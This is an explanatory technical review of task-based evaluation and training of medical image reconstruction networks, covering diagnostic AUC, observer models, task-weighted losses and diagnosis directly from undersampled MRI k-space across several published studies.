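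Software can combine evidence from every pixel of a finding, which makes large findings resistant to noise. Suppose a finding is 1 unit brighter than its surroundings, and each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging $n$ pixels divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

Doubling the noise lowers PSNR by 6 dB and halves the SNR, with very different results for the two findings below.

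| Size of finding | SNR | AUC | SNR with doubled noise | AUC with doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pixels | 10 | over 0.999 | 5 | over 0.999 |
| 4 pixels | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Errors in a real reconstruction are not independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging helps less than this. But large structures have another advantage in MRI because they depend mainly on the center of k-space, which fast scans usually sample well. The K2S scans, for example, fully sampled a central square of k-space. Large findings also tend to offer several cues. An enlarged heart changes the outline on both sides of the chest, so software may recognize it even if one border is blurred.

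An average score can hide losses on small findings. If the AUC for one of 12 findings fell from 0.80 to 0.68 and the rest did not change, the mean would fall by only 0.01. The same problem arises within a single finding, because AUC is an average over the diseased patients. If one in ten patients with lung lesions had very small ones that reconstruction erased, and the AUC for those patients dropped from 0.80 to 0.50, the overall AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.77, the same drop that Wohlrapp and colleagues observed for lung lesions with the U-Net. Their drop could come from a slight loss in every patient or a complete loss in a few, and only a breakdown by lesion size could distinguish the two.

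Software also becomes inaccurate if the image is bad enough. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) had generative networks redraw small areas of mammograms containing a lesion, then tested classifiers trained on the originals on the redrawn versions. When SSIM was about 0.98 or higher, the AUC for distinguishing benign from malignant lesions changed by no more than 0.005. With a diffusion model that altered the images much more, the AUC for masses fell from 0.80 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

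They then varied how much of the image the diffusion model redrew. At an SSIM of 0.87, the AUC for all lesions was unchanged. It was 0.06 lower at 0.59, 0.17 lower at 0.50 and 0.29 lower at 0.34. Fidelity therefore did predict performance over a wide range of SSIM, although differences near the top of that range had little effect. Competing reconstruction methods often have similar scores, which may be why PSNR and SSIM are unhelpful for choosing among them.

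The drop in AUC also depended on the task. With the diffusion model's main setting, it was 0.11 for telling a mass from a calcification and 0.25 for telling benign from malignant. The networks in this study redrew finished images instead of reconstructing them from scanner data, and they received the lesion's class as an input, which would not be available for a new patient. The SSIM values are therefore not safe limits for a real scanner.

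### Can a diagnostic network stand in for a radiologist?

If software will make the measurement or diagnosis in practice, testing images with that software is the right approach. Many of these studies aim more broadly to use a network as a quick substitute for radiologists, who cannot read thousands of images for every new reconstruction method.

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) directly compares radiologists with neural networks in mammography and gives reason for caution. Ten radiologists read 720 examinations, each blurred by a randomly chosen amount, and neural networks read the same examinations at every level of blur.

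For soft-tissue lesions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks worse at separating malignant cases from the rest. The networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas that radiologists considered suspicious. For microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, mild blurring made the radiologists steadily worse but not the networks. A developer who used these networks to judge a denoiser could therefore reject smoothing that barely affects how well radiologists assess soft-tissue lesions, or accept smoothing that hides microcalcifications from them.

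When Makino and colleagues combined the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test set had only 30 malignant soft-tissue cases, but a similar average score is not enough to show that a network reads images as a radiologist does.

After retraining on blurred mammograms, the networks separated soft-tissue cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp ones. The blurred images had kept enough information, but the original networks could not use it. Bertrand and Cardei prefer to keep the classifier fixed, because a retrained one might compensate for artifacts and hide a real loss of information. However, retraining cannot recover evidence that is no longer in the image. It can instead hide the difficulty that existing software, or a radiologist new to such images, would have with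 them.

Developers can also train a neural network to judge images, which makes a more flexible model observer. Mai and colleagues found no model observers in the studies they reviewed, but *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) used a neural-network observer to assess MRI scans at 16.4x acceleration with small artificial signals inserted. A U-Net's images had better PSNR and SSIM than a conventional reconstruction and looked closer to the full scan, but in one example the U-Net made a single signal look like two. An observer trained for this task can catch such an error, but its results apply to the inserted signals, not to diseases it wasn't trained to detect.

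## How is a reconstruction trained on the diagnosis, and what does it then keep?

Developers train a reconstruction network on the diagnosis by attaching a second network, the reader, which makes a decision from the reconstructed image. They add the reader's error to the loss. In most experiments so far, software has found or outlined lesions better in the resulting images than in images from a network trained on fidelity alone. The images keep the features the reader uses. How well they keep everything else depends mainly on the weight of the fidelity term and on whether the reader changes during training.

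### How the reader's error reaches the reconstruction

Let $\hat m = G_\theta(m_u)$ be the reconstruction of a degraded image $m_u$, let $m$ be the reference image, and let $d$ be the correct diagnosis. The reader $R$ has its own adjustable weights $\phi$. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell_{\text{fid}}(\hat m,\, m) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{task}}\big(R_\phi(\hat m),\, d\big)\big]$$

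The first term can be any fidelity loss, such as mean squared error. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the second term is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. It is 0 if that probability is 100%, 0.693 if it is 50%, and 2.3 if it is 10%. For outlines, developers often use 1 minus the Dice score as the second term. Some papers give the two terms weights of $1-C$ and $C$, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = C/(1-C)$.

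In each training step, the reconstruction network produces an image, the reader turns it into a probability, and the loss compares that probability with the correct diagnosis. The program then works backward. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the reader's error, adds this to the corresponding figure for fidelity, and passes the sum into the reconstruction network. For one image, the calculation is

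$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial \theta}\right)^{T}\left[\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{fid}}}{\partial \hat m} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{task}}}{\partial \hat m}\right]$$

The simplest reader multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of disease $p$ with a sigmoid function. With cross-entropy loss, the task derivative for pixel $i$ is then $(p-d)\,w_i$, where $d$ is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. If the reader gives a diseased patient a probability of 30%, the derivative is $-0.7\,w_i$. The optimizer moves against the derivative, so it adjusts the reconstruction network to brighten pixels with positive weights and darken pixels with negative ones. Once the reader gives that patient a probability of 99%, the factor shrinks from 0.7 to 0.01, and the task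 term has little further effect. For pixels with a weight of zero, the task derivative is always zero, so only the fidelity term keeps them accurate.

### What happens to the reader during training

Developers can freeze the reader's weights $\phi$ or train them jointly with the reconstruction network. To get a frozen reader, developers first train it on good images and then fix its weights. The error still passes back through it, but only the reconstruction network changes, so that network has to produce images that this particular reader can already use. With either kind of reader, developers can also start with a reconstruction network already trained on fidelity and fine-tune it, training all of its layers or only the last few a little further with the combined loss.

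Joint training has a weakness that Adler, Lunz and colleagues (2018), in *Task adapted reconstruction for inverse problems*, describe. Suppose the loss contains only the task term and the best pair of networks consists of a reconstruction network $G$ and a reader $R$. For any reversible change $B$ to the image,

$$\big(R \circ B\big)\circ\big(B^{-1}\circ G\big) = R\circ G$$

so the pair $B^{-1}\circ G$ and $R\circ B$ makes exactly the same diagnoses. The reconstruction network might produce photographic negatives, for instance, and the reader might learn to read negatives. It could also scramble the pixels in a fixed order. The task loss cannot distinguish these images from recognizable ones. Adding even a small fidelity term removes this ambiguity. K-nirsh, the winner of the K2S knee challenge, finished training without such a term, which could explain the wrong brightness values in its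 images.

Freezing the reader during training prevents most of these changes, because a frozen reader would misread, for example, a photographic negative of the image. The reconstruction can still change in any way that does not affect the reader's output.

### When the network can keep only one feature

Suppose a network can pass on only one of two features. The first is the brightness of normal anatomy, which has a variance of 100 across patients. The second is a faint lesion cue, which is 1 unit above average in patients with the disease and 1 unit below in those without it. If half the patients have the disease, the cue has a variance of 1. The network's best estimate of the feature it drops is that feature's average, so the mean squared error equals the feature's variance.

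| What the network keeps | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Total loss at λ = 100 | Total loss at λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 1 | 0.693 | 70.3 | 139.6 |
| Lesion cue | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A network trained on squared error alone keeps the anatomy. Its image is 99% accurate by the share of variance it preserves, and the reader can only guess at the diagnosis. A network trained on the diagnosis alone keeps the cue, and its reader is always right, but the image shows the same average anatomy for every patient. With the combined loss, the two choices are equally good when

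$$1 + 0.693\,\lambda = 100$$

which gives a weight of about 143. Written as $C$, this is 0.993, so a developer who gave the task 90% or even 99% of the weight would still get an image without the cue.

The weight at which the choice flips also depends on the units of the pixel values. If a program divides all pixel values by 10, the squared errors become 0.01 and 1, and the choice flips at a weight of 1.43 instead. A task weight from one study is therefore of little use in another study that scales pixel values differently. Real networks can keep part of each feature, so their images usually change gradually as the weight rises. If the network could pass on both features in full, the two objectives would not conflict.

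### Handwritten digits and brain scans

Adler and colleagues tested the combined loss on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They simulated very poor CT scans of the digits, with five viewing angles and about 60 photons per line, and trained one network to reconstruct the digit and another to recognize it. In their formula $C$ is the weight on the task, but in their results it is the weight on fidelity. The table uses $C$ as the weight on fidelity.

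| Training | Weight on fidelity | Digits recognized | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction first, then the reader | – | 96.01% | 9.0 |
| Joint | 0.999 | 96.61% | 9.0 |
| Joint | 0.5 | 97.00% | 9.2 |
| Joint | 0.01 | 96.74% | 12.8 |
| Task only | 0 | 96.70% | 19.7 |

A reader trained on the true digits recognized 97.76% of digits. Joint training with equal weights closed more than half of the gap to that figure and made the images only 2% less faithful. Removing the fidelity term more than doubled the image error and slightly reduced recognition. The task-only images might have been even worse if Adler and colleagues had not first trained that reconstruction network on fidelity.

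In the second test, which was closer to medicine, the networks reconstructed brain CT images from 30 angles and outlined the gray matter, which matters in conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Gray and white matter have similar brightness on CT. When fidelity had nearly all the weight, the images kept this low contrast, which made outlining harder. As the task weight rose, the networks exaggerated the contrast between the two tissues. When the task had nearly all the weight, the outlines were usable but the images were useless as pictures of the brain. The best compromise was a fidelity weight between about 0.5 and 0.9.

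The exaggerated contrast could help a person see why the software drew an outline where it did, but it would mislead anyone who used the brightness as a measurement. The experiment used only 100 training images and had no diseased tissue to find, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would preserve a lesion.

Several standard reconstruction methods, including filtered back projection with a filter that leaves no frequency at zero, lose none of the information the reader needs under common assumptions about noise. A good enough reader with unlimited training data could then do as well with those images as with any others. Adler and colleagues therefore call it flawed to argue that joint training should win because a separately trained reconstruction network could discard needed information. The advantage of joint training must come from the limits of real networks and of the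 way developers train them. These limits also explain why denoising can help a classifier that has few examples to learn from.

### A frozen reader for liver CT

In *Task-Adaptive Low-Dose CT Reconstruction*, Sefercioglu, Unal and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and jointly trained readers. They simulated low-dose versions of 131 liver CT scans and trained the same type of reconstruction network with different losses. A separate network, trained on full-dose images and then frozen, outlined the liver and its tumors in all the reconstructed images. Its Dice score on full-dose images was 0.87.

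| Training | Task weight | PSNR | Dice with the frozen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0 | 36.0 dB | 0.28 |
| BM3D (a conventional denoising filter) | – | 34.2 dB | 0.63 |
| Frozen reader | 0.1 | 32.2 dB | 0.63 |
| Frozen reader | 0.5 | 30.7 dB | 0.71 |
| Frozen reader | 0.9 | 31.2 dB | 0.71 |
| Joint training | 0.1 | 30.9 dB | 0.33 |
| Joint training | 0.5 | 31.7 dB | 0.01 |
| Joint training | 0.9 | 22.0 dB | less than 0.001 |

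The network trained on squared error had the best PSNR, but the reader performed poorly on its images. In the example that Sefercioglu and colleagues show, the reader labeled liver as tumor and missed the real tumor. When the reconstruction network was trained with the frozen reader at a weight of 0.5 or 0.9, the reader outlined the liver and tumor almost as well as on the full-dose scan. PSNR fell by about 5 dB, which is roughly a threefold increase in mean squared error, but these images looked close to the full-dose scan and less grainy than the image with the best PSNR.

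The comparison by Sefercioglu and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that their method substantially outperforms joint training. They scored every image with the same frozen segmentation network that had guided their own method. The jointly trained reconstruction network had adapted to a different segmentation network, for which they report no Dice scores. A jointly trained pair might outline tumors well in images that the frozen network cannot segment.

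The results show that jointly trained images can be of little use to a reader they were not trained with. At a task weight of 0.5, the frozen reader detected almost nothing in the jointly trained images, even though their PSNR was higher than that of the images trained with the frozen reader. A hospital that sent such images to another company's software could have the same problem.

BM3D images had a lower PSNR than those from the network with ordinary training, but a Dice score more than twice as high. The network's low Dice score may therefore reflect a reader that was unusually sensitive to the texture of its output, and retraining the reader on that output might have recovered much of the loss. It is also untested whether a second reader, or a radiologist, would do better on images from the network trained with the frozen reader.

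### Repairing a CT denoiser

In the 2021 study by Li and colleagues, deeper denoising networks improved RMSE and SSIM but made faint spots harder to detect, and some of this detectability seemed to be lost in the last layer. Three of those researchers, Li, Li and Anastasio, then tried to repair a network of this kind in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising* (2022). They first trained a CT denoiser on squared error, then attached a one-layer reader and trained it together with the denoiser's last few layers, using the combined loss and leaving the earlier layers fixed. *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising* (Li, Li and Anastasio, 2024) used the same method with more tasks. The two papers describe the simulated scanner and its dose differently, but their fidelity scores agree to four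 decimal places, so they are better treated as one experiment.

The images were patches of lung CT, 120 pixels wide, with simulated low-dose noise. Half contained an artificial nodule, which could be anywhere in the lung. The test set had 10,000 images with a nodule and 10,000 without. The table shows how the one-layer reader performed before and after the researchers fine-tuned the last three layers.

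| Layers in the denoiser | AUC after ordinary training | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.575 | 0.698 |
| 11 | 0.571 | 0.715 |
| 13 | 0.553 | 0.707 |
| 15 | 0.550 | 0.713 |

The improvement is far too large to be chance, given a standard error of 0.003, and deeper networks no longer did worse. Fine-tuning only the last one or two layers produced most of the gain, which fits the 2021 evidence that the last layer discards useful features.

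Fidelity fell only slightly until the task had nearly all the weight. With three layers fine-tuned, a task weight of 0.7 raised RMSE by 1.3%, from 1.344 to 1.361. A weight of 0.9 raised it by 5%, and a weight of 0.99 raised it by 57%. SSIM fell from 0.942 before fine-tuning to 0.939, 0.937 and 0.876 at these three weights. AUC kept rising with the weight, but a developer could get a large share of the benefit at 0.7 with almost no change in RMSE or SSIM.

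The images became blurrier as the task weight rose, even though the method makes nodules easier to find. A reader that only adds up weighted pixels does not need sharp edges. It also searches poorly, because its weights are the same wherever the nodule is. The fine-tuned layers may have partly compensated by turning a nodule at any position into a change that a fixed sum can detect. If so, the improvement would be smaller for a radiologist, who can already search. Li and colleagues compared the AUCs with those for ordinary denoising, so this does not show that the fine-tuned images are better than the noisy originals.

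### Choosing which observer to help

The choice of reader affects which other observers benefit. In a version of the task with the nodule always at the center, Li and colleagues trained with two different readers and tested the images with four observers, including a CHO. One reader used cross-entropy. The other imitated the Hotelling observer, with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{HO}} = \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{K}\,\mathbf{w} - 2\,\mathbf{w}^T\Delta\bar{\mathbf{g}}$$

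when half the images contain a nodule. The first term is how much the observer's score varies within a group, and the second rewards a difference between the groups. The Hotelling weights minimize this loss for a given set of images, and substituting them gives

$$\ell_{\text{HO}} = -\,\Delta\bar{\mathbf{g}}^T\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\Delta\bar{\mathbf{g}} = -\,\text{SNR}^2$$

Minimizing this loss therefore trains the denoiser to directly raise the Hotelling observer's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In the earlier example of two neighboring patches, where the SNR was 1.25, the loss would be −1.56.

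AUC tended to rise with the task weight for all four observers, which suggests that the benefit extended beyond the reader used in training. But the CHO, the observer meant to resemble a person, improved greatly only with the Hotelling loss at high weights, not with the cross-entropy reader. Li and colleagues suggest using a model of human vision as the reader if people will interpret the images. They also found that the benefit shrank when the detection task changed after training.

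Other CT researchers have built the observer into the loss in different ways. *DEMIST* (Rahman, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 method by Ongie and colleagues whose task term is a model observer's signal-to-noise ratio, and a 2021 method by Han and colleagues that uses a perceptual loss. According to Rahman and colleagues, these studies and Li and colleagues' support the idea that protecting task features helps detection, but the tests were simplified. Some used two-dimensional images, a lesion known exactly in advance, or the true phantom as the training target, which a hospital does not have.

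### Heart scans with protected channels

DEMIST is a denoiser for low-dose heart SPECT. It has no reader network. Instead, its task term compares the denoised image with the normal-dose image after both have passed through the frequency channels of a model observer:

$$\ell_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{C}\,\big\lVert (\mathbf{S}\mathbf{U})^T(\mathbf{f}_{\text{normal}} - \mathbf{f}_{\text{denoised}})\big\rVert^2$$

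As in the CHO, $\mathbf{U}$ holds the $C$ channel patterns, and $\mathbf{S}$ moves them to center them on the perfusion defect. The program averages this over patients and several slices. In a healthy heart, it centers the channels where the researchers would have put a defect. The program needs to know the position only during training, not for a new patient's scan.

Unlike pixel-by-pixel squared error, this term penalizes a faded defect more than random errors of the same size. Suppose a defect covers 50 pixels and the denoiser gets each of them wrong by 1 unit. If the errors all have the same sign, so that the defect fades, a channel that adds up the 50 pixels changes by 50, and its squared error is 2,500. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the channel's squared error averages only 50. The pixel-by-pixel squared error adds up to 50 in both cases.

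Rahman and colleagues used scans of 338 patients with normal hearts from two scanner models. They randomly discarded part of the recorded radiation to simulate 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the normal dose, and inserted artificial defects of various sizes and severities. They used scans from 184 patients to train the network, 40 to choose the task weight and 114 to test the network. Six of the 18 defect types in the test were of a size absent from the training data.

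At all three doses, a CHO detected defects significantly better in DEMIST images than in the same low-dose images without denoising. It also detected them significantly better than in images from the same denoiser trained only on squared error. The squared-error denoiser generally did not improve detection and sometimes made it worse, as in the earlier heart studies. DEMIST's advantage over it was significant in 15 of 18 comparisons by defect size, severity and dose, but in only four of six by scanner and dose. Detection in DEMIST images was still worse than in normal-dose images.

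Fidelity scores gave almost no hint of this difference.

| Images | RMSE at 6.25% of dose | RMSE at 12.5% | RMSE at 25% | SSIM at 6.25% of dose | SSIM at 12.5% | SSIM at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 6.87 | 4.81 | 3.16 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary denoiser | 5.00 | 4.10 | 2.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| DEMIST | 5.58 | 4.01 | 2.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

DEMIST was clearly less faithful than the ordinary denoiser only at the lowest dose, where its RMSE was 12% higher. A developer who looked only at the fidelity scores for that dose would have rejected DEMIST, even though it had better detection.

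Rahman and colleagues split the CHO's signal-to-noise ratio into contrast and variance to see what each network had kept. For the two defect types they show, both networks reduced the variance, which helps detection. The ordinary denoiser also reduced the average difference between hearts with and without a defect, while DEMIST preserved it. In the example images, raising the task weight made the defect clearer and the background rougher, whereas Li and colleagues' CT images became blurred. The difference is probably because DEMIST's task term requires the region around the defect to match the normal-dose scan, while training with a one-layer reader requires only that the reader's answer be correct.

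The test favored DEMIST in one respect, since the CHO used the kind of channels that the loss protects. A second observer gave similar results, but it also used channels. Neither observer had to search for the defect, so the test did not penalize false defects elsewhere in the heart. Neither this test nor Li and colleagues' CT experiments included human readers, and both groups say that studies with human readers are needed. CHOs with these channels have matched people well on conventional heart SPECT images, so DEMIST could plausibly help doctors.

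### Prostate lesions in fast MRI

Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues (2026) combined joint training with the scanner's own measurements in *End-to-end prostate lesion segmentation and detection from undersampled diffusion-weighted MRI*, and tested the approach on 269 prostate examinations from the fastMRI project. Diffusion-weighted MRI shows how freely water moves through tissue, and this movement is often restricted in cancer. Sixty-four of the patients had a lesion rated 4 or 5 on PI-RADS, the five-point scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer.

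The reconstruction network had six stages. In each, a small network refined the image, and a data-consistency step then pulled it toward the k-space samples the scanner recorded. A second network outlined the lesions. The loss weighted the Dice error at 0.7, a form of cross-entropy that emphasizes badly classified points at 0.15, and fidelity at 0.1.

To separate the contributions, Rotkopf and colleagues trained four versions with the same design. In two of them, they trained the reconstruction on fidelity, froze it, and then trained the outlining network on its images. Sefercioglu and colleagues did the reverse and froze the reader. Rotkopf and colleagues' results are for a nominal acceleration of 8x, with 16 of 100 k-space lines kept.

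| Training | Data consistency | Dice at 8x |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 0.222 |
| Reconstruction first, then frozen | Yes | 0.175 |
| Joint | No | 0.164 |
| Reconstruction first, then frozen | No | 0.123 |

Adding joint training to a reconstruction with data consistency raised Dice by about 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.085). Adding data consistency to a jointly trained reconstruction raised it by 0.06 (0.027 to 0.091). Data consistency, which keeps the image close to the measurements, therefore helped at least as much as training on the lesions. Morshuis and colleagues also obtained their best knee outlines with methods that enforced data consistency.

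With all the samples, joint training had no clear advantage. Its Dice score was 0.395, compared with 0.385 for an outlining network that used a fixed conventional reconstruction. This makes sense if a full scan already gives the outlining network nearly everything it can use. Both scores were low even with a full scan, and the network labeled about half the volume of PI-RADS 4 lesions as normal.

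The better outlines did not improve detection of patients with a lesion. From a full scan to 8x, the AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.633 with joint training and from 0.765 to 0.635 with the fixed reconstruction. Dice was computed only on the 64 patients with a target lesion, so false outlines in the other 205 did not affect it. For the AUC, each patient's score was the total volume the network outlined, so an outline in the wrong place counted as much as a correct one. The training loss rewarded accurate outlines and had no term for ranking patients.

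It is hard to tell what the images kept, because Rotkopf and colleagues report no fidelity scores for the network's images and their examples show the outlines on top of conventional reconstructions. The outlines imply that the jointly trained images preserved more of the lesions' shape or contrast in a form the second network could use. It is unknown whether a radiologist could see the difference. One radiologist marked the reference lesions without biopsy results, so the Dice scores measure agreement with that reader rather than with confirmed cancer.

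## Can a diagnosis be made without forming an image?

Software can detect some knee and brain abnormalities almost as well from 5% to 10% of the usual k-space samples as from a full scan, without producing an image for anyone to view. It does worse when those samples contain little of the disease signal. Researchers have tested the newest systems mainly on simulated scans.

### Why a yes-or-no answer may need less data

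An image of 320 × 320 pixels has 102,400 brightness values, while the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit of information. Zhang, Kafali and colleagues argue in *No Image, No Problem* (2026) that getting a diagnosis from incomplete k-space data is therefore a much better-posed problem than recovering the image. Many images may fit the same samples, but if all of them show a torn ligament, the software doesn't need to determine which one is correct.

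The argument fails when some of those images show the tear and others don't. A scanner measures spatial frequencies rather than the 1-bit answer, and the frequencies it measures must contain enough of the disease signal. If the lines of k-space vary independently, each sampled line adds a term to SNR², as each combination of channels did for the CHO, and skipping a line removes its term. Suppose a full scan has an SNR of 3 and a fast scan collects only the central 8% of the lines.

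| Where the disease signal lies | AUC with all lines | AUC with the central 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of SNR² in the central lines | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spread evenly over all lines | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Only in the skipped lines | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, probably have a concentrated signal, while a tiny lesion's signal is more evenly spread.

Collecting fewer samples shortens the scan, and a reconstruction network could use the same samples, so leaving out the image does not save scan time by itself. Forming an image does not have to lose information either. In *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace the missing samples with zeros and give their network the resulting image, because a program can recover every measured sample from it. Ordinary displayed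 images do lose information. Each pixel starts as a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, and *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (2026) notes that reconstruction can discard the phase.

### Training the choice of lines

Most fast scans use a sampling pattern designed by hand. In learned sampling, a program chooses the pattern during training. It can give each line a probability of selection and adjust the probabilities to reduce a loss, just as it adjusts a network's weights. An adaptive sampler chooses different lines for different patients, based on what the scanner has already measured.

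The loss can still measure image quality. In *KELP*, Dhar, Gautam and Ravishankar (2025) trained a network that uses the low-frequency data from a knee scan to select the remaining lines, with the aim of improving reconstruction. With a diagnostic loss, such a network instead tends to select lines that help separate patients with and without the disease.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two objectives on knee scans in *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making*. The sampler trained on image quality kept choosing lines near the center of k-space, while the one trained on diagnosis chose from a wider range of frequencies, and its choices varied more between patients.

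### Knee, brain and prostate findings

In *On the Feasibility of Machine Learning Augmented Magnetic Resonance* (2023), Singhal, Sudarshan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect disease directly from a small part of k-space. With 5% of the samples for knees and 8% for brains and prostates, these classifiers performed about as well as those given images from full scans.

Their method first trains a classifier on k-space data with randomly chosen lines missing. It then tries many sampling patterns and keeps the one that leads the classifier to assign the highest probability to the correct answers. The classifier forms a kind of image internally by filtering the data and applying an inverse Fourier transform, then passes the magnitudes to an ordinary image-recognition network. But its training does not require this internal image to look like the patient.

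*Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction* (Yen, Singhal et al., 2024) replaced the fixed pattern with an adaptive sampler called ASMR, which starts with no data and selects one line at a time. After each line, a frozen classifier estimates the probability of disease, and the sampler gets a higher reward if the correct answer has become more probable. An 8% budget for a 400-line knee scan is 32 lines.

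The table compares ASMR with Singhal and colleagues' method as Yen and colleagues reran it. The scores are AUCs for individual slices.

| Finding | Fixed pattern, 5% | Fixed pattern, 8% | ASMR, 5% | ASMR, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee ligament (ACL) sprain | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Meniscus tear | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.942 | 0.947 |
| Less common knee abnormalities | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
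| Brain edema (swelling) | 0.820 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
| Enlarged ventricles | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.906 |
| Brain mass | 0.805 | 0.824 | 0.862 | 0.877 |
| General category of abnormal brain | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.749 |
| Suspected significant prostate cancer | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.785 | 0.787 |

On six of the eight tasks, ASMR used 8% of the samples and came within 2% of a classifier that used images from full scans. Its AUC also averaged 0.07 higher on brains and 0.03 higher on knees than a sampler trained to improve reconstruction. The same classifier processed the lines from both samplers, so the higher AUC supports choosing lines to improve the diagnosis. It does not show that forming an image from those lines would have made the diagnosis less accurate.

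Adaptive choice may also account for only a small part of ASMR's advantage over the fixed pattern. On knees, ASMR's AUC was about 0.05 higher on average, but it fell by only about 0.013 when ASMR's classifier used randomly chosen lines instead. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from differences between the classifiers.

The prostate results are the least encouraging. With 8% of the samples, ASMR had a specificity of about 50% at a sensitivity of 90%. Only 6% of the test slices had a suspicious lesion, so among 1,000 slices the software would find 54 of the 60 with a lesion and wrongly flag about 470 of the 940 without one. Each patient had about 31 slices, so most healthy patients could have at least one flagged slice. Singhal and colleagues had proposed fast MRI partly because existing screening tests have low specificity and lead to unnecessary biopsies. A rule that combined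 the results from a patient's slices might do better, but Yen and colleagues did not test one.

### Similar AUC, different patients missed

The earlier *The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic* (Du, Dharmakumar and Tsaftaris, 2024) used adaptive sampling to detect meniscus tears, with results comparable to those from full k-space. The 2025 system detects an injury and then grades its severity in the same scan. Early in the scan, its reward depends mainly on detection, and later mainly on severity.

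For ACL sprains, Du and colleagues also tested a more conventional method, in which a network reconstructed an image and a classifier trained on full scans was applied to it. The table shows the AUC for detecting a sprain.

| Share of samples | Direct diagnosis | Through a reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.832 | 0.782 |
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.840 |
| 30% | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The AUC for full scans was 0.902. At 10% sampling, classifying the undersampled data directly clearly worked better than classifying reconstructed images, but the direct classifier had been trained on undersampled data, while the other had not been retrained for reconstructed images. At 30% sampling, the two approaches performed equally well.

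The drop from 0.902 to 0.893 was small and the total number of missed sprains barely changed, but more of the missed sprains were high-grade. The test set contained 65 slices with a high-grade sprain and 42 with a milder one. With full scans, the software missed 7 high-grade and about 8 milder sprains. With 10% of the samples, it missed an average of 11.6 high-grade and about 5 milder ones. Lowering the detection threshold would recover some of the missed sprains but produce more false positives.

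The severity results show that a full-scan classifier can be a weak baseline. Its AUC for severity was 0.710, while the direct system reached 0.881 with 10% of the samples. A tenth of the data cannot contain more information than all of it, so the full-scan classifier, which had only 1,120 training slices with a sprain, must have used its data poorly.

### Heart measurements from simulated k-space

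Zhang and colleagues built a more general system, k-MTR, for heart MRI. They had no raw scanner data, so they simulated it from 42,000 sets of moving heart images from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They added an artificial phase to the images, applied a Fourier transform and deleted some of the resulting samples.

Training has three stages. First, one network learns to fill in missing k-space data while another learns to fill in missing parts of images. The two networks then learn to produce similar representations for the same person's undersampled k-space and full images, and different representations for different people. Finally, the k-space network learns specific tasks, such as estimating the volume of a heart chamber or recognizing a disease.

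The table shows average errors on 1,000 test subjects. The fast scans had an acceleration factor of 4, and the comparison model is ResNet-50, an ordinary image network.

| Measurement | Full images, ResNet-50 | Aliased fast images, ResNet-50 | Fast k-space, k-MTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, share of blood pumped per beat (percentage points) | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.14 |
| Left ventricle, volume when full (mL) | 6.58 | 7.35 | 8.15 |
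| Left ventricle, muscle mass (g) | 5.51 | 7.01 | 7.20 |
| Right ventricle, share of blood pumped per beat (percentage points) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.28 |

k-MTR was more accurate than the network given aliased images on eight of the 12 measurements and less accurate on four, mostly by small amounts. Full images gave a smaller error on 11. Zhang and colleagues did not test the approach a hospital would be more likely to use, in which a modern network removes the aliasing and another then measures the heart.

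For coronary artery disease, k-MTR had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.708 for the better of two networks that read full images. Only roughly 74 of the 1,000 people in the test set had the disease, so chance could explain k-MTR's lead. The scores were 0.697 and 0.691 for high blood pressure, and 0.710 and 0.717 for a separate hypertension label. At 8x, k-MTR outlined heart structures with an average Dice score of 0.85. At 16x, it failed on some measurements.

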